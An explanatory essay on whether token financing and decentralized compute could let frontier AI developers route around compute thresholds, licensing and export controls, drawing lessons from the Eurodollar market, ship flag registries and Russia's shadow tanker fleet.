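# Could decentralized financing let frontier AI development route around national regulation?

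## The rules at issue and what it would take to avoid them

Decentralized financing of artificial intelligence means paying for a model by selling or issuing crypto tokens, units that people trade over the internet without a bank, instead of selling shares or borrowing. Some projects also pay strangers in tokens to lend their computers instead of building a data center. The leading developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are still ordinary companies with offices, bank accounts and paying customers, and national rules rely on that. If a token-funded network could produce frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), a government might find nobody to contact and no building to inspect.

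Three kinds of rules are at issue. Compute thresholds trigger legal duties when a model's training uses more than a set amount of computation. Licensing forbids an activity until an official permits it. Export controls limit which goods, software or technology may go to which foreign places or persons.

### Thresholds, licenses and export controls

A model's training compute is the total number of simple arithmetic operations used to train it, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares it to the distance a car has traveled, rather than its speed. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI set the first government threshold, with reporting duties above 10^26 operations, a one followed by twenty-six zeros. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

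The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, each set a threshold that is in force today. Most of the terms below come from the European Commission's *General FAQ* and from the text of SB 53 in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
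| Threshold | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 operations |
| What counts toward it | All training, including fine-tuning and the making of synthetic data | The original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes |
| Who must comply | Whoever places the model on the EU market, wherever based | Whoever trains such a model or starts to; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
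| An early duty | Notify the Commission within two weeks | Publish a transparency report by the day of release |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation |

The European Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models and therefore carries "systemic risk". The provider may contest this, and the Commission may also designate a model below the threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Publishing a model's trained parameters so that anyone can run it, known as releasing open weights, spares smaller models some paperwork but does not exempt models with systemic risk from these duties.

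These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the provider, and that refusing to answer a request for information is itself an offense. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler (2026) in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions.

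California relies on disclosure. Every developer above the threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and large developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which companies supply the evidence and public bodies check it. New York and Illinois have since passed similar frontier-AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares.

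SB 53's heavier duties depend on revenue in the preceding calendar year. A network that paid for its computers by selling tokens could train a very large model while earning almost nothing from customers, and it might then owe only the lighter duties. The act's definitions don't include "gross revenues", so it is unclear whether the proceeds of a token sale count.

California's threshold may also no longer cover much of the frontier. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), discloses that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations. The largest models may still exceed that figure, but a developer can evidently reach the frontier, or come close, without crossing the threshold, and needs no token financing to do so.

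Licensing in the strict sense is rare, and neither the EU nor any American state requires developers in general to get permission before they train a frontier model. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California has no standard a model must meet before release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a 2024 bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety tests, yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly. In September 2026 he asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent verification and kill switches. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, urged the US Senate in May 2023 to create an agency that would license the most capable models, but Congress has not done so.

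China has the closest thing to a working licensing system. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with regulators, which in practice means waiting for approval before launch. The requirement applies to public release, not to training.

Export controls are the oldest of these instruments and restrict hardware most strongly. Since October 2022 the United States has required a license to send the most advanced AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, to China. It has changed the limits several times, sometimes loosening them and sometimes tightening them, and such controls remain in force in December 2026. They do require prior permission, but the chip exporter has to request it, and the developer who wants to train on the chips may be on another continent. The controls can also apply to foreign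 manufacturers whose products depend on American technology.

### Why governments regulate computing power

Training a frontier model takes skilled people, data, algorithms and computers, and the computers are the hardest to hide and the easiest to withhold. The H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia and a common yardstick, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. At 40 percent of that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or roughly 32,000 H100s running continuously for ninety days. With cooling, they would draw something like 45 megawatts. By mid-2025 the largest runs already needed well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households use, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025). An installation of that size needs permits and a grid connection, and its neighbors notice it.

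Computing power is also excludable, meaning that a supplier can keep someone from using it. A chipmaker can refuse to ship and a cloud company can close an account, but nobody can take back an algorithm once it is public. Computing power is quantifiable too. Pistillo and colleagues stress that a developer can estimate training compute before starting and a regulator can verify it afterward, so both sides know in advance whether a duty applies. Testing the capabilities of a finished model comes too late to give them that notice.

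The supply chain for AI chips also includes three chokepoints, suppliers that an activity cannot do without and that a government can control. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers outside China train on, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and TSMC depends on a single Dutch firm, ASML, for its most precise machines.

Advocates of compute thresholds concede that the approach has weaknesses. Better algorithms achieve the same performance with less computation. Pistillo and colleagues cite research estimating that this progress is equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in about two and a half years, and a fixed threshold will gradually miss models its drafters meant to cover. Pistillo and colleagues therefore recommend using a threshold as a filter that triggers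 closer scrutiny, with a procedure for updating it.

Few companies make AI chips, but many more organizations hold them. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-funded frontier developers together probably used under half. Token projects hope to draw on the rest, much of which belongs to cloud companies, other businesses, governments and universities.

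### Tokens, blockchains and markets for computing power

A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that many computers keep in identical copies. The participants follow a shared rule for deciding which new entries are valid, and because they all have copies, no single participant can change past entries unnoticed. Bitcoin, which started in 2009, was the first blockchain to gain wide use. A token is a unit that such a ledger tracks. Whoever holds the secret key to a token can send it to anyone, in any country, without a bank. Many blockchains can also store and run small programs that send a payment automatically once a stated condition is met.

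In a token sale, a project creates new tokens, keeps some and sells the rest. Buyers usually pay in an established cryptocurrency or in stablecoins, which are tokens meant to hold the value of a currency, mostly the dollar, and usually backed by a company's reserves. Buyers usually receive no shares or vote in a company. Some want the token to pay for the project's service, and others expect its price to rise.

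A project can also skip the sale and pay the people who do its work in new tokens, called emissions, which its software creates on a schedule. Emissions dilute existing holders' stakes, and workers who pay for electricity in dollars can keep working only as long as someone else buys their tokens. The amount of training the network can fund therefore depends on outside demand for its token.

A decentralized compute market uses this machinery to rent out AI chips. An owner lists chips at a price, a renter chooses an offer and deposits tokens, and a program on the blockchain releases the money as the work proceeds. Akash is a working example. Some of these markets are permissionless, meaning that no operator approves the participants, so the renter may be anonymous to everyone else involved. A conventional cloud company, by contrast, has a contract with its customer, a payment record and usually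 a legal department that answers official letters.

### Money, computers, legal home and customers

To put frontier AI beyond national regulation, a developer would have to move four things out of regulators' reach, and moving one would do little to move the others.

Tokens most directly affect how a developer raises money. A developer can sell them to anonymous buyers around the world instead of issuing shares or borrowing from a bank, and no bank has to approve the transfer. But chipmakers and power companies want dollars or euros, so at some point the tokens have to pass through an exchange or a stablecoin issuer. These are companies with physical addresses, and most large economies regulate them.

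A project's legal home is easier to choose. A developer can incorporate in a country without AI rules, or set up a foundation there and describe the project as software that nobody owns. The second option leaves unclear who counts as the developer of a model that thousands of strangers trained, and a court may not accept that nobody does.

Every computer sits in some government's territory, but a training run can use computers in many places at once. Kryś and colleagues ask policymakers to distinguish between distributed and decentralized training. In distributed training, one organization runs the work across several sites that it owns or rents, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralized training, many independent owners pool their machines over the internet. The startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, this way in 2024, using machines on several continents.

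The underlying technique is the same. Each site holds a full copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data, and the sites periodically combine their results into one version. Newer methods cut the traffic between sites by as much as a factor of 500, and the INTELLECT-1 machines needed to synchronize only once every 38 minutes, over ordinary internet connections. These methods don't reduce the total computation, however. A run of 10^26 FLOP still takes the equivalent of 32,000 H100s for three months, wherever the chips are, so Kryś and colleagues expect chip export controls to remain relevant.

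For a regulator, distributed and fully decentralized training differ in who is in charge. In distributed training, one company is still responsible for everything, and using more sites doesn't change its duties. Fully decentralized training would have no such company, but in 2025 no project had yet reached that point. INTELLECT-1, for example, was coordinated by Prime Intellect.

Moving abroad would not free a developer from the EU's AI Act if it kept its European customers, and customers are the hardest thing for a developer to give up. The Act applies to any provider that offers a model on the European market, whether through a download, a cloud service or an app, and a provider based abroad must generally appoint a representative in the EU. Keeping the model private may not avoid the Act either, because the Commission also counts internal use that is essential to a service for others or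 that affects people's rights in the Union. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies against assuming that an in-house model is out of scope.

Regulatory arbitrage means lawfully arranging an activity so that lighter rules apply, while evasion means breaking rules that do apply. A developer that incorporates and trains in a country without a compute threshold, and gives up the European market, is engaging in arbitrage. One that sells to Europeans and never notifies the Commission is evading the law. Splitting a training run among several cloud providers is not arbitrage, because the EU and California both count a model's total compute. It only makes that total harder for outsiders to see. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring" and regard it as a growing risk, since low-communication training methods make it easier. Detecting it would be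 difficult.

Activities in banking, shipping and finance have escaped national regulation before. Three questions make those episodes comparable with frontier AI: what left the regulator's reach, what could not leave, and what the government did next.

Suppose a developer registers a foundation offshore, raises a billion dollars in a token sale, rents chips in four countries and sells access to businesses in Germany and France. It has moved its legal home and some of its money offshore, but its chips and customers remain within regulators' reach. Each chip is under some government's jurisdiction and came from a supplier subject to US law. Because the customers are in the EU, the European Commission can fine the foundation and, if it ignores the fine, restrict the model's access to the European market. How well that works depends on how much the developer needs those customers, and a project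 that is funded by token buyers and gives its model away has much less to lose.

The third question matters because the rules can also change. The Commission must adjust its 10^25 threshold when technology changes. California's Department of Technology must recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to redefine "frontier model" and "frontier developer". It must also consider whether parties other than the developer could verify who falls under the definition.

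## The Eurodollar market and dollars beyond American rules

In the 1950s, banks in London began accepting deposits in US dollars and lending them out, largely free of American banking rules. Bankers call such deposits Eurodollars. The term is unrelated to the euro and now covers dollar deposits at banks anywhere outside the United States, including Singapore and the Cayman Islands. This is probably the largest case of money moving beyond its home government's rules, and nearly all of it was lawful arbitrage.

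### Moscow's dollars and Midland's pounds

The Soviet Union earned dollars from its exports and worried about where to keep them. The economist Milton Friedman's 1969 essay *The Euro-Dollar Market* explains that the Russians remembered the United States impounding their dollar holdings during the Second World War and wanted dollars that it could not seize. Two Soviet-owned banks, one in London and one in Paris, reportedly made the first deposits, according to the conference paper *Unintentionally Co-creating the International Financial System*.

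British banks had a different reason to want dollars. *The Origins of the Eurodollar Market in London* (Schenk, 1998) uses archives to trace the innovation to Midland Bank in mid-1955. The Bank of England had raised interest rates to fight inflation, and savers were moving money out of bank deposits, which paid a little over 2 percent, into government bills, which paid more than 4. Replacing that money by borrowing from the Bank of England would have cost 4.5 percent. According to an article in the magazine Popula, based on Schenk's research, Midland instead borrowed dollars for thirty days at 1⅞ percent, exchanged them for pounds, and agreed in advance on a price for buying the dollars back. Even after paying for that agreement, it got its pounds for less than 4.5 percent.

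### One deposit, step by step

In an example from Friedman's essay, a sheikh has $1 million at Morgan Guaranty, a New York bank. He writes a check for the whole sum and deposits it with Bank H in London. Bank H also has an account at Morgan, so the check moves the million from the sheikh's account to Bank H's. No law requires Bank H to hold reserves, but it sets aside 10 percent out of prudence and lends the other $900,000 to a British company, UK Ltd., which puts the money in its own account at Morgan.

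| | Bank H's books in London | Owner of the $1 million at Morgan in New York |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Nothing | The sheikh |
| After the deposit | Bank H owes the sheikh $1,000,000 | Bank H |
| After the loan | Bank H still owes the sheikh $1,000,000, and UK Ltd. owes Bank H $900,000 | Bank H ($100,000) and UK Ltd. ($900,000) |

Morgan holds the same million throughout, but the sheikh and UK Ltd. now have $1.9 million in deposits between them. No American authority had any say in the loan.

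The process can repeat. If UK Ltd. spends its loan on Russian timber and the seller deposits the money at another London bank, that bank can keep $90,000 and lend $810,000. If every loan came back to London in full, total deposits could reach $1 million + $0.9 million + $0.81 million + …, or $10 million. If only half of each loan came back, the total would be about $1.8 million. Nobody knew the true share, and central bankers spent much of the early 1970s arguing about whether the market was adding to inflation.

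Neither the depositor nor the borrower needs any connection to America. *Eurodollar banking and currency internationalisation* (He and McCauley, 2012) gives the example of a Middle Eastern central bank in the 1970s that deposits $10 million with a London bank, which lends the money to a Brazilian oil importer. The loan is on the London bank's books and under foreign law. The payment still typically runs through accounts at American banks, as it does in Friedman's example.

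### The rules that London banks avoided

Regulation Q, a Federal Reserve rule, capped the interest that American banks could pay on savings and time deposits. According to Federal Reserve History's *Interest Rate Controls (Regulation Q)*, the cap had little effect in 1955, when US Treasury bills paid 1¾ percent and banks could pay up to 2½ percent on savings. By 1966 Treasury bills paid nearly 5 percent. Whenever market rates exceeded the cap, depositors moved money to London, and American banks borrowed from the Eurodollar market to replace it.

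American banks also had to keep part of their deposits in reserve at the Federal Reserve, where the money earned nothing. He and McCauley (2010), in *Offshore markets for the domestic currency*, give a formula for the Eurodollar rate at which an American bank would pay the same for money at home and abroad:

Eurodollar rate = (domestic deposit rate + deposit insurance premium) ÷ (1 − reserve requirement)

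Suppose the domestic deposit rate is 4 percent, the reserve requirement is 3 percent, and deposit insurance costs nothing. An American bank can lend only 97 cents of each dollar deposited, so each dollar it lends costs it 4 ÷ 0.97, or about 4.12 percent. A London bank with no reserve requirement could offer the depositor up to 0.12 percentage points more. At a domestic rate of 10 percent, the gap widens to 0.31 points, which helps explain why so much money moved into Eurodollars when interest rates rose sharply between 1979 and 1982.

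The Kennedy administration proposed the Interest Equalization Tax in 1963 to slow the flow of dollars out of the country, and President Johnson signed it in September 1964 (Falkowski 2023, *Johnson Signs the Interest Equalization Tax Act*). It taxed Americans who bought foreign securities. According to a 1963 summary of the bill in the CIA's files, this would raise foreigners' cost of raising money in the United States by about one percentage point. The government also pressed American banks to lend less abroad. The Boston Fed's *Competition & Opportunity* concludes that these restrictions drove American banks and foreign borrowers into the Eurodollar market.

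The Eurodollar market, excluding most deposits that banks placed with one another, grew from $60 billion in 1970 to $400 billion in 1977. By mid-2010, banks outside the United States held $4.9 trillion in dollar claims on nonbank customers, about a quarter of all such claims. By a broader measure that includes bonds, nonbank borrowers outside the United States owed $14.3 trillion in dollars at the end of 2025, according to Financial Afrik's *The Eurodollar Engine* (2026).

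Most of this growth came after the original rules had gone. Congress phased out the interest caps in the 1980s, and the Federal Reserve cut the reserve requirement on large deposits to zero in 1990. Yet at the end of 2008, foreign customers other than banks still kept about three-quarters of their dollar deposits outside the United States. He and McCauley's 2010 paper suggests that many depositors want to hold dollars without exposing them to American seizure or disruption, much as the Soviet banks did. Others find the time zone, language or accounting rules more convenient. Repealing a rule that drove an activity abroad may therefore not bring it back.

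### Why Britain allowed it and the United States tolerated it

In 1955 Britain was restricting credit at home and rationing the use of sterling abroad. Schenk attributes London's success to the authorities combining these controls with relative freedom in international finance. Walter Wriston, a former head of Citibank, makes the same point in *Dumb Networks and Smart Capital* (2007), recalling that the Bank of England left Eurodollars alone even when it controlled sterling. Dollar loans between foreigners brought London fees and jobs and put little pressure on the pound.

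Other jurisdictions competed with London for the business. Bankers who negotiated loans in London often recorded them in Nassau or the Cayman Islands, where taxes were lower. Goodfriend (1998), in *Eurodollars*, argues that regulating the market would have required every country to turn away unregulated business, and that any country doing so would have lost income, tax revenue and jobs. In 1981 the United States joined the competition by letting banks open International Banking Facilities, separate sets of books at American offices that are exempt from many domestic rules as long as the customers are foreign.

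The Federal Reserve made American banks hold reserves against their net borrowing from their foreign branches, and against loans to American customers that those branches recorded. It could enforce this because American banks had to report their branches' activities. Foreign banks did not have to, so they recorded loans to American companies offshore and avoided the cost of reserves. During the 1980s they took half or more of the market for large American corporate loans. Avoiding the reserve rule was only one of their advantages, but it shows how a control on domestic firms can favor foreign competitors whose books the regulator cannot see.

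The United States also had reasons not to push harder. Foreign lending became the biggest source of revenue for American banks in the 1970s. *Cooperation and the Fed Swap Network* summarizes findings by Robert McCauley and Catherine Schenk that the Federal Reserve was already using its currency agreements with foreign central banks to steady Eurodollar funding in the 1960s.

Historians disagree about whether banks evaded government control or governments allowed the Eurodollar market to grow. Economists have tended to emphasize market forces, as banks looked for ways around domestic restrictions and growing trade needed dollar credit. Schenk's account of Midland fits this view for the early years, since a private bank acted first. Helleiner (2015), in *States and the Reemergence of Global Finance*, first published in 1994, argues that governments permitted and encouraged the growth of global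 finance. On his account, Britain wanted London to be an international financial center again, and the United States gained from foreigners' willingness to hold dollars. Burn (2006), in *The State, the City and the Euromarkets*, emphasizes the City of London, where bankers adapted the methods of the nineteenth-century market in trade bills to get around postwar restrictions on international finance.

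Committee records from the 1970s support the view that officials played a large role in the Eurodollar market. *Financial globalization as positive integration* (Braun, Krampf and Murau, 2020) examines the archives of a committee that central bankers from the leading industrial countries set up in Basel in 1971. West Germany's central bank wanted restrictions in all major countries, and Italy's proposed a protected area within the European Common Market. The Bank of England opposed both plans, and in February 1973 the committee failed to agree on either. Its members had also discovered that central banks' own deposits made up about a fifth of the market. They resolved to stop adding to these deposits, but many central banks continued to do so.

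After oil prices quadrupled between October 1973 and March 1974, the same officials came to depend on the market. Oil exporters had more dollars than they could spend, importers needed to borrow dollars, and the US Treasury wanted private banks to lend the exporters' dollars to the importers. Private banks created the Eurodollar market, but governments had a real opportunity to restrain it before 1973 and chose not to. A token-funded developer might not find a host government as willing as Britain was.

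### What stayed in New York

American banks continued to settle offshore dollar payments. He and McCauley (2010) argue that an offshore market can flourish only if its banks are free to keep working balances with banks in the currency's home country. When Washington restricted capital flows in the 1960s, it did not block the payments that settled offshore deals. Many of these payments go through CHIPS, a privately owned New York system that nets banks' debts to one another. On an average day in 1991, CHIPS handled about 150,000 transfers worth $866 billion, according to the Richmond Fed.

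The offshore market still depends on the Federal Reserve in a crisis. A London bank can create dollar deposits, but it can't create the reserves that banks use to settle with each other. Two banks active in Eurodollars, Franklin National in New York and Herstatt in Germany, failed in 1974. That September the central bank governors announced that "means are available" to provide emergency money and would be used if necessary. The governors were deliberately vague about the details, but Braun and colleagues argue that bankers took the statement as a promise of support and that the market could not have grown so fast without it. In the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve's dollar lending to foreign central banks peaked at $586 billion.

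In 2014 the United States used its control over dollar settlement to prosecute BNP Paribas, a French bank. The bank pleaded guilty to moving billions of dollars through the American financial system for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, all under US sanctions. Much of the business broke no European law, but American prosecutors could charge the bank because the dollars had passed through New York. It paid almost $9 billion, and New York's financial regulator barred it for a year from clearing dollars for some of its business lines.

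The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which Congress passed in 2010, requires foreign banks to report the offshore accounts of American taxpayers. A bank that doesn't report them loses 30 percent of certain payments from the United States to a tax, which few international banks can afford.

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, built a general theory from cases like these. Newcomers to a network tend to connect to the members that already have the most connections, so worldwide networks of money and data end up running through a few hubs, many of them in the United States. A government that has legal authority over a hub, and domestic institutions capable of using that authority, can gather information from the traffic or cut an opponent off. Farrell and Newman call these the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect. FATCA is mainly a way of gathering information,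 while the penalty on BNP Paribas came from the power to cut a bank off. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, observes that the theory challenges how scholars had long thought about globalization.

One objection is that coercion gives its targets a reason to leave the network. China and Russia have built their own payment systems, and Soviet fear of seizure contributed to the rise of the Eurodollar market. Stacie Goddard, in a chapter of the book edited by Drezner, Farrell and Newman (2020), argues that interdependence also gives weapons to states that want to change the existing order. The objection may prove right over several decades, but so far few borrowers have left. Dollar credit to borrowers outside the United States grew 8.5 percent in 2025, the fastest rate since 2014, the year of the BNP Paribas case.

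### Turning tokens into chips and electricity

A developer that raises money in tokens still has to pay its suppliers in ordinary currency. If it sells the tokens for dollars, the money passes through a bank that needs access to New York. If it pays in stablecoins, it depends on an issuer that keeps reserves in the ordinary financial system and can often freeze the tokens. A supplier could accept the developer's own token, but would then have to find a buyer for it.

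Such a developer's payments would not be large enough to stand out. A billion dollars was just over 0.1 percent of the value of a day's payments on CHIPS in 1991. Banks and exchanges would have to recognize the project from what they knew about their customers.

They would also need a legal reason to refuse it. BNP Paribas had violated American sanctions, but no American law limits how much compute a developer may use to train a model. The European Union has a compute threshold, but its officials can't order New York banks to enforce it. They would have to act through banks and exchanges in Europe, or persuade Washington to impose sanctions on the developer.

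A developer could avoid the dollar by selling tokens for a Gulf state's currency and using it to pay a data center there. American officials would have no payment to block. The Gulf state's regulators would still supervise the banks and exchanges, and American export controls would still apply to the data center's chips.

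## Ship registries and the choice of a legal home

Shipowners have been choosing their own regulators for about a century. A Greek company can buy a tanker, register it in Liberia, hire a Filipino crew and carry Gulf oil to Japan. The company then answers mainly to Liberia for the ship's safety, even if the ship never calls there. A developer that set up a foundation in a small state to train models under that state's laws would be making the same kind of choice.

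### How a ship takes the law of its flag

No country governs the high seas, so international law attaches each ship to the country where its owner registers it. The ship flies that country's flag, and that country's law applies on board. Article 91 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets each state set its own conditions for registering ships, and Article 94 requires it to exercise effective control over the ships it accepts (IMO, the UN shipping agency, *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters*). On the high seas, no other country may normally board, inspect or divert the ship (FleetLeaks, *EU Cracks Down on Russia's Shadow Fleet*, 2026).

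Some countries run closed registries, which accept only ships with an owner or crew from that country. Open registries also accept foreigners' ships. Trade unions and other critics call the flags of open registries "flags of convenience".

Panama's registry was the first to attract many foreign owners. In 1922 the United American Lines moved two of the largest American liners, the Reliance and the Resolute, to Panama's flag because of Prohibition. The liners could then sell alcohol once they were three miles from shore, according to a report from that year in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. Cheaper labor became a stronger motive. American unions preferred to blame taxes, repair costs and inspections, but admitted to a Senate committee that wages made up perhaps 90 percent of the American flag's cost disadvantage, according to a 1954 U.S. Naval Institute article.

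Liberia opened a ship registry because Panama's had become expensive. Carlisle's *The "American Century" Implemented* (1980) explains that by the end of the Second World War Panamanian officials were demanding private payments from shipowners. Edward Stettinius, a former US Secretary of State, saw an opportunity and helped draft a maritime code for Liberia in 1948. His company ran the registry and kept about two-thirds of the revenue. According to the Liberian Registry's *Sharing Our Milestones*, the first ship joined in March 1949, and Liberia passed Panama in tonnage in 1955. The Marshall Islands opened a registry in 1988 and gained ships while Liberia was at war.

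The world fleet had a capacity of about 2.5 billion deadweight tons on 1 January 2026, according to *Maritime and other transport* from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Deadweight tons measure how much a ship can carry.

| Largest registries | Million deadweight tons | Share of world fleet | Largest owners | Million deadweight tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 447 | 18% | Greece | 397 |
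| Panama | 350 | 14% | China | 377 |
| Marshall Islands | 318 | 13% | Japan | 243 |

The owners pay lower wages and taxes and get quick paperwork. In 1999 the American company SeaLand had 28 of its 63 ships under foreign flags and saved up to $3.5 million a year on each. The registries charge little by comparison. World Defense Review (2011) put the registry's contribution to Liberia's treasury at about $13 million a year. If SeaLand saved the maximum on all 28 ships, its total was about $98 million a year, several times what Liberia's government earned from its entire fleet. A registry needs little more than an office, which in Liberia's case is in Virginia, so a small state can sell its flag cheaply.

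### Inspecting ships in port

Governments first tried to restrict who could grant a flag. A 1958 treaty required a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, and Article 91 of the Law of the Sea Convention repeats the phrase without defining it. In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea decided, in a case about the tanker Saiga, that the requirement exists to make flag states do their job better and doesn't let other countries challenge a ship's registration. A 1986 UN convention would define the link by ownership, management and crew, but it needs 40 member states with a quarter of the world's tonnage to take effect. By March 2020 it had fifteen members, including Liberia but not Panama, Greece, China or Japan, and it is still not in force.

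Port inspections had more effect, and they required no agreement about flags. A country has full authority over its own harbors and can set conditions for using them. In March 1978 the Liberian-flagged tanker Amoco Cadiz ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tons of oil. Fourteen European governments responded with the 1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control (Paris MoU), under which they coordinate inspections of foreign ships in their ports.

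Inspectors check a ship's certificates, equipment and living quarters against international treaties, even if its flag state never signed them. They can hold an unsafe ship until the owner repairs it and ban repeat offenders from the region's ports. In 2015 they carried out 17,858 inspections, detained 595 ships and banned 11. The participating governments also rank flags by detention record and publish the ranking. Ships under badly ranked flags face more frequent inspections, so owners who choose a careless registry lose time in port. Similar arrangements cover the Asia-Pacific region, and the US Coast Guard runs its own inspections.

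The United States went further after the Exxon Valdez, an American-flagged tanker, ran aground in Alaska in 1989. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 applied to any tanker trading to American ports, whatever its flag. New tankers needed double hulls, and single-hulled tankers had to leave the trade in stages by 2015. Owners also had to prove they could pay for a spill up to a set limit. The limit does not apply if they were grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule. America imported so much oil that few large tanker owners could ignore its ports. In 1992 the International Maritime Organization (IMO) made double hulls, or an equivalent design, mandatory for new tankers worldwide.

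Private firms enforce much of this. Classification societies certify that a ship's hull and machinery meet technical standards, and many flag states also pay them to do official inspections. P&I clubs, insurers that shipowners own jointly, cover damage to third parties, including damage from oil spills. A dozen clubs insure about 90 percent of the world's oceangoing tonnage. They usually require a ship to be certified by an approved classification society. Under an international treaty, ports can ask any large oil tanker for proof of insurance. An owner can change a ship's flag in a day, but the ship can't trade normally without a recognized insurer and classification society.

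These firms also will not do everything a government asks. When the Coast Guard asked for direct guarantees under the 1990 act, the P&I clubs refused, because claimants could then have sued them without going through the shipowner. New specialist companies sold the guarantees instead.

### How far safety converged

The largest open registries now score about as well as traditional maritime countries. The International Chamber of Shipping, the shipowners' association, rates flags on 19 criteria, such as port inspection results and treaty ratification. According to MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026), the ten largest flag states, which cover about 70 percent of the world fleet, have at most one potential negative indicator each. Five of them are open registries (the Bahamas, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and Panama). Shipowners have an interest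 in this result, and ratifying a treaty doesn't make a ship safe. However, port detention records, which come from governments, also support a good rating for Liberia. FreightWaves' *Liberian flag challenges 'flags of convenience'* reports that the Paris MoU has consistently placed Liberian ships on its "white list" of good performers. The Liberian registry says that companies hiring ships prefer flags with good records.

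Panama had lost its white-list place and had to work to get it back. According to The Maritime Executive, a trade magazine, the registry screened applicants more strictly, improved its own inspections and checked high-risk ships before they reached European ports. Its registered tonnage fell about 5 percent over the same period. A registry that depends on respectable owners has reason to accept such a loss.

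Standards across ship registries converged most on things port inspectors can see. Inspectors don't check where an owner pays corporate tax, and the wage gap that led American owners to register ships in Panama persisted through every safety reform. Registering abroad let owners avoid their home countries' taxes and labor costs, but their ships still had to meet the hull standards of the countries they traded with.

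### The sanctioned oil fleet

In December 2022 the G7 countries, the European Union and Australia barred their companies from shipping or insuring Russian crude oil sold above $60 a barrel. Because most marine insurance came from those countries, governments expected the insurers to enforce the price. Russia and its traders assembled a "shadow fleet" of old tankers that operate without Western owners or insurers.

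The *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026) from KSE Institute, a Ukrainian research center, counts 184 shadow tankers among the 285 tankers that carried Russian oil in October 2026. The shadow tankers carried 3.6 million of the 5.4 million barrels that Russia exported by sea each day, and 93 percent of them were more than fifteen years old. Many change flags repeatedly. Of the 41 tankers that had carried Russian oil under Equatorial Guinea's flag since December 2025, 20 had switched from Cameroon's or Sierra Leone's flag, and 12 had already left Equatorial Guinea's.

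Some shipowners skip real registries and buy forged papers from websites that impersonate a maritime authority, sometimes for a country that has no international registry. Schuler's *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (2026) reports that the IMO has identified 587 ships under false flags, up from 529 in April. Marine Insight's *IMO Identifies 529 False-Flagged Ships Ahead Of Key Legal Sub-Committee Meeting* adds that 356 of the 529 had no classification society. False flags are especially common in the Iranian oil trade, where the data company Windward estimates that 62 percent of the roughly 430 tankers fly them, according to The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions*.

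Shadow tankers' insurance is doubtful too. KSE Institute found that 78 of the 184 shadow tankers had Russian insurance, and that 70 of those 78 were under sanctions. FleetLeaks' *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026) describes the grounding off Oman of the Caroline Bezengi, a tanker built in 2001 that was carrying 800,000 barrels of Russian crude. The company registered as its owner had already dissolved, the flag state had suspended its registry for fraud, and no insurer came forward. Cleanup estimates run from $200 million to $500 million, and Oman has no obvious party to recover the money from.

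A ship flying a false flag, however, risks being boarded. Without a valid registration it has no nationality, and Article 110 of the Law of the Sea Convention allows any country's warship to board a vessel it reasonably suspects of being stateless. European navies and coast guards used this power repeatedly in 2026. On 1 December an EU naval force boarded the tanker Soufia 1 in the Arabian Sea and confirmed that it was stateless.

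Owners responded by moving to a real flag. *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (Wickenden, 2026) counts 40 shadow ships under false flags at the end of October, down from 112 a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of the shadow fleet's Russian oil carried under Russia's flag rose from 6 to 47 percent. *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying 'Round the Russian Flag?*, from the British defense institute RUSI, points out that Russia had benefited from keeping its distance from these ships. Russia no longer keeps that distance, and some of the tankers have had military escorts through the English Channel.

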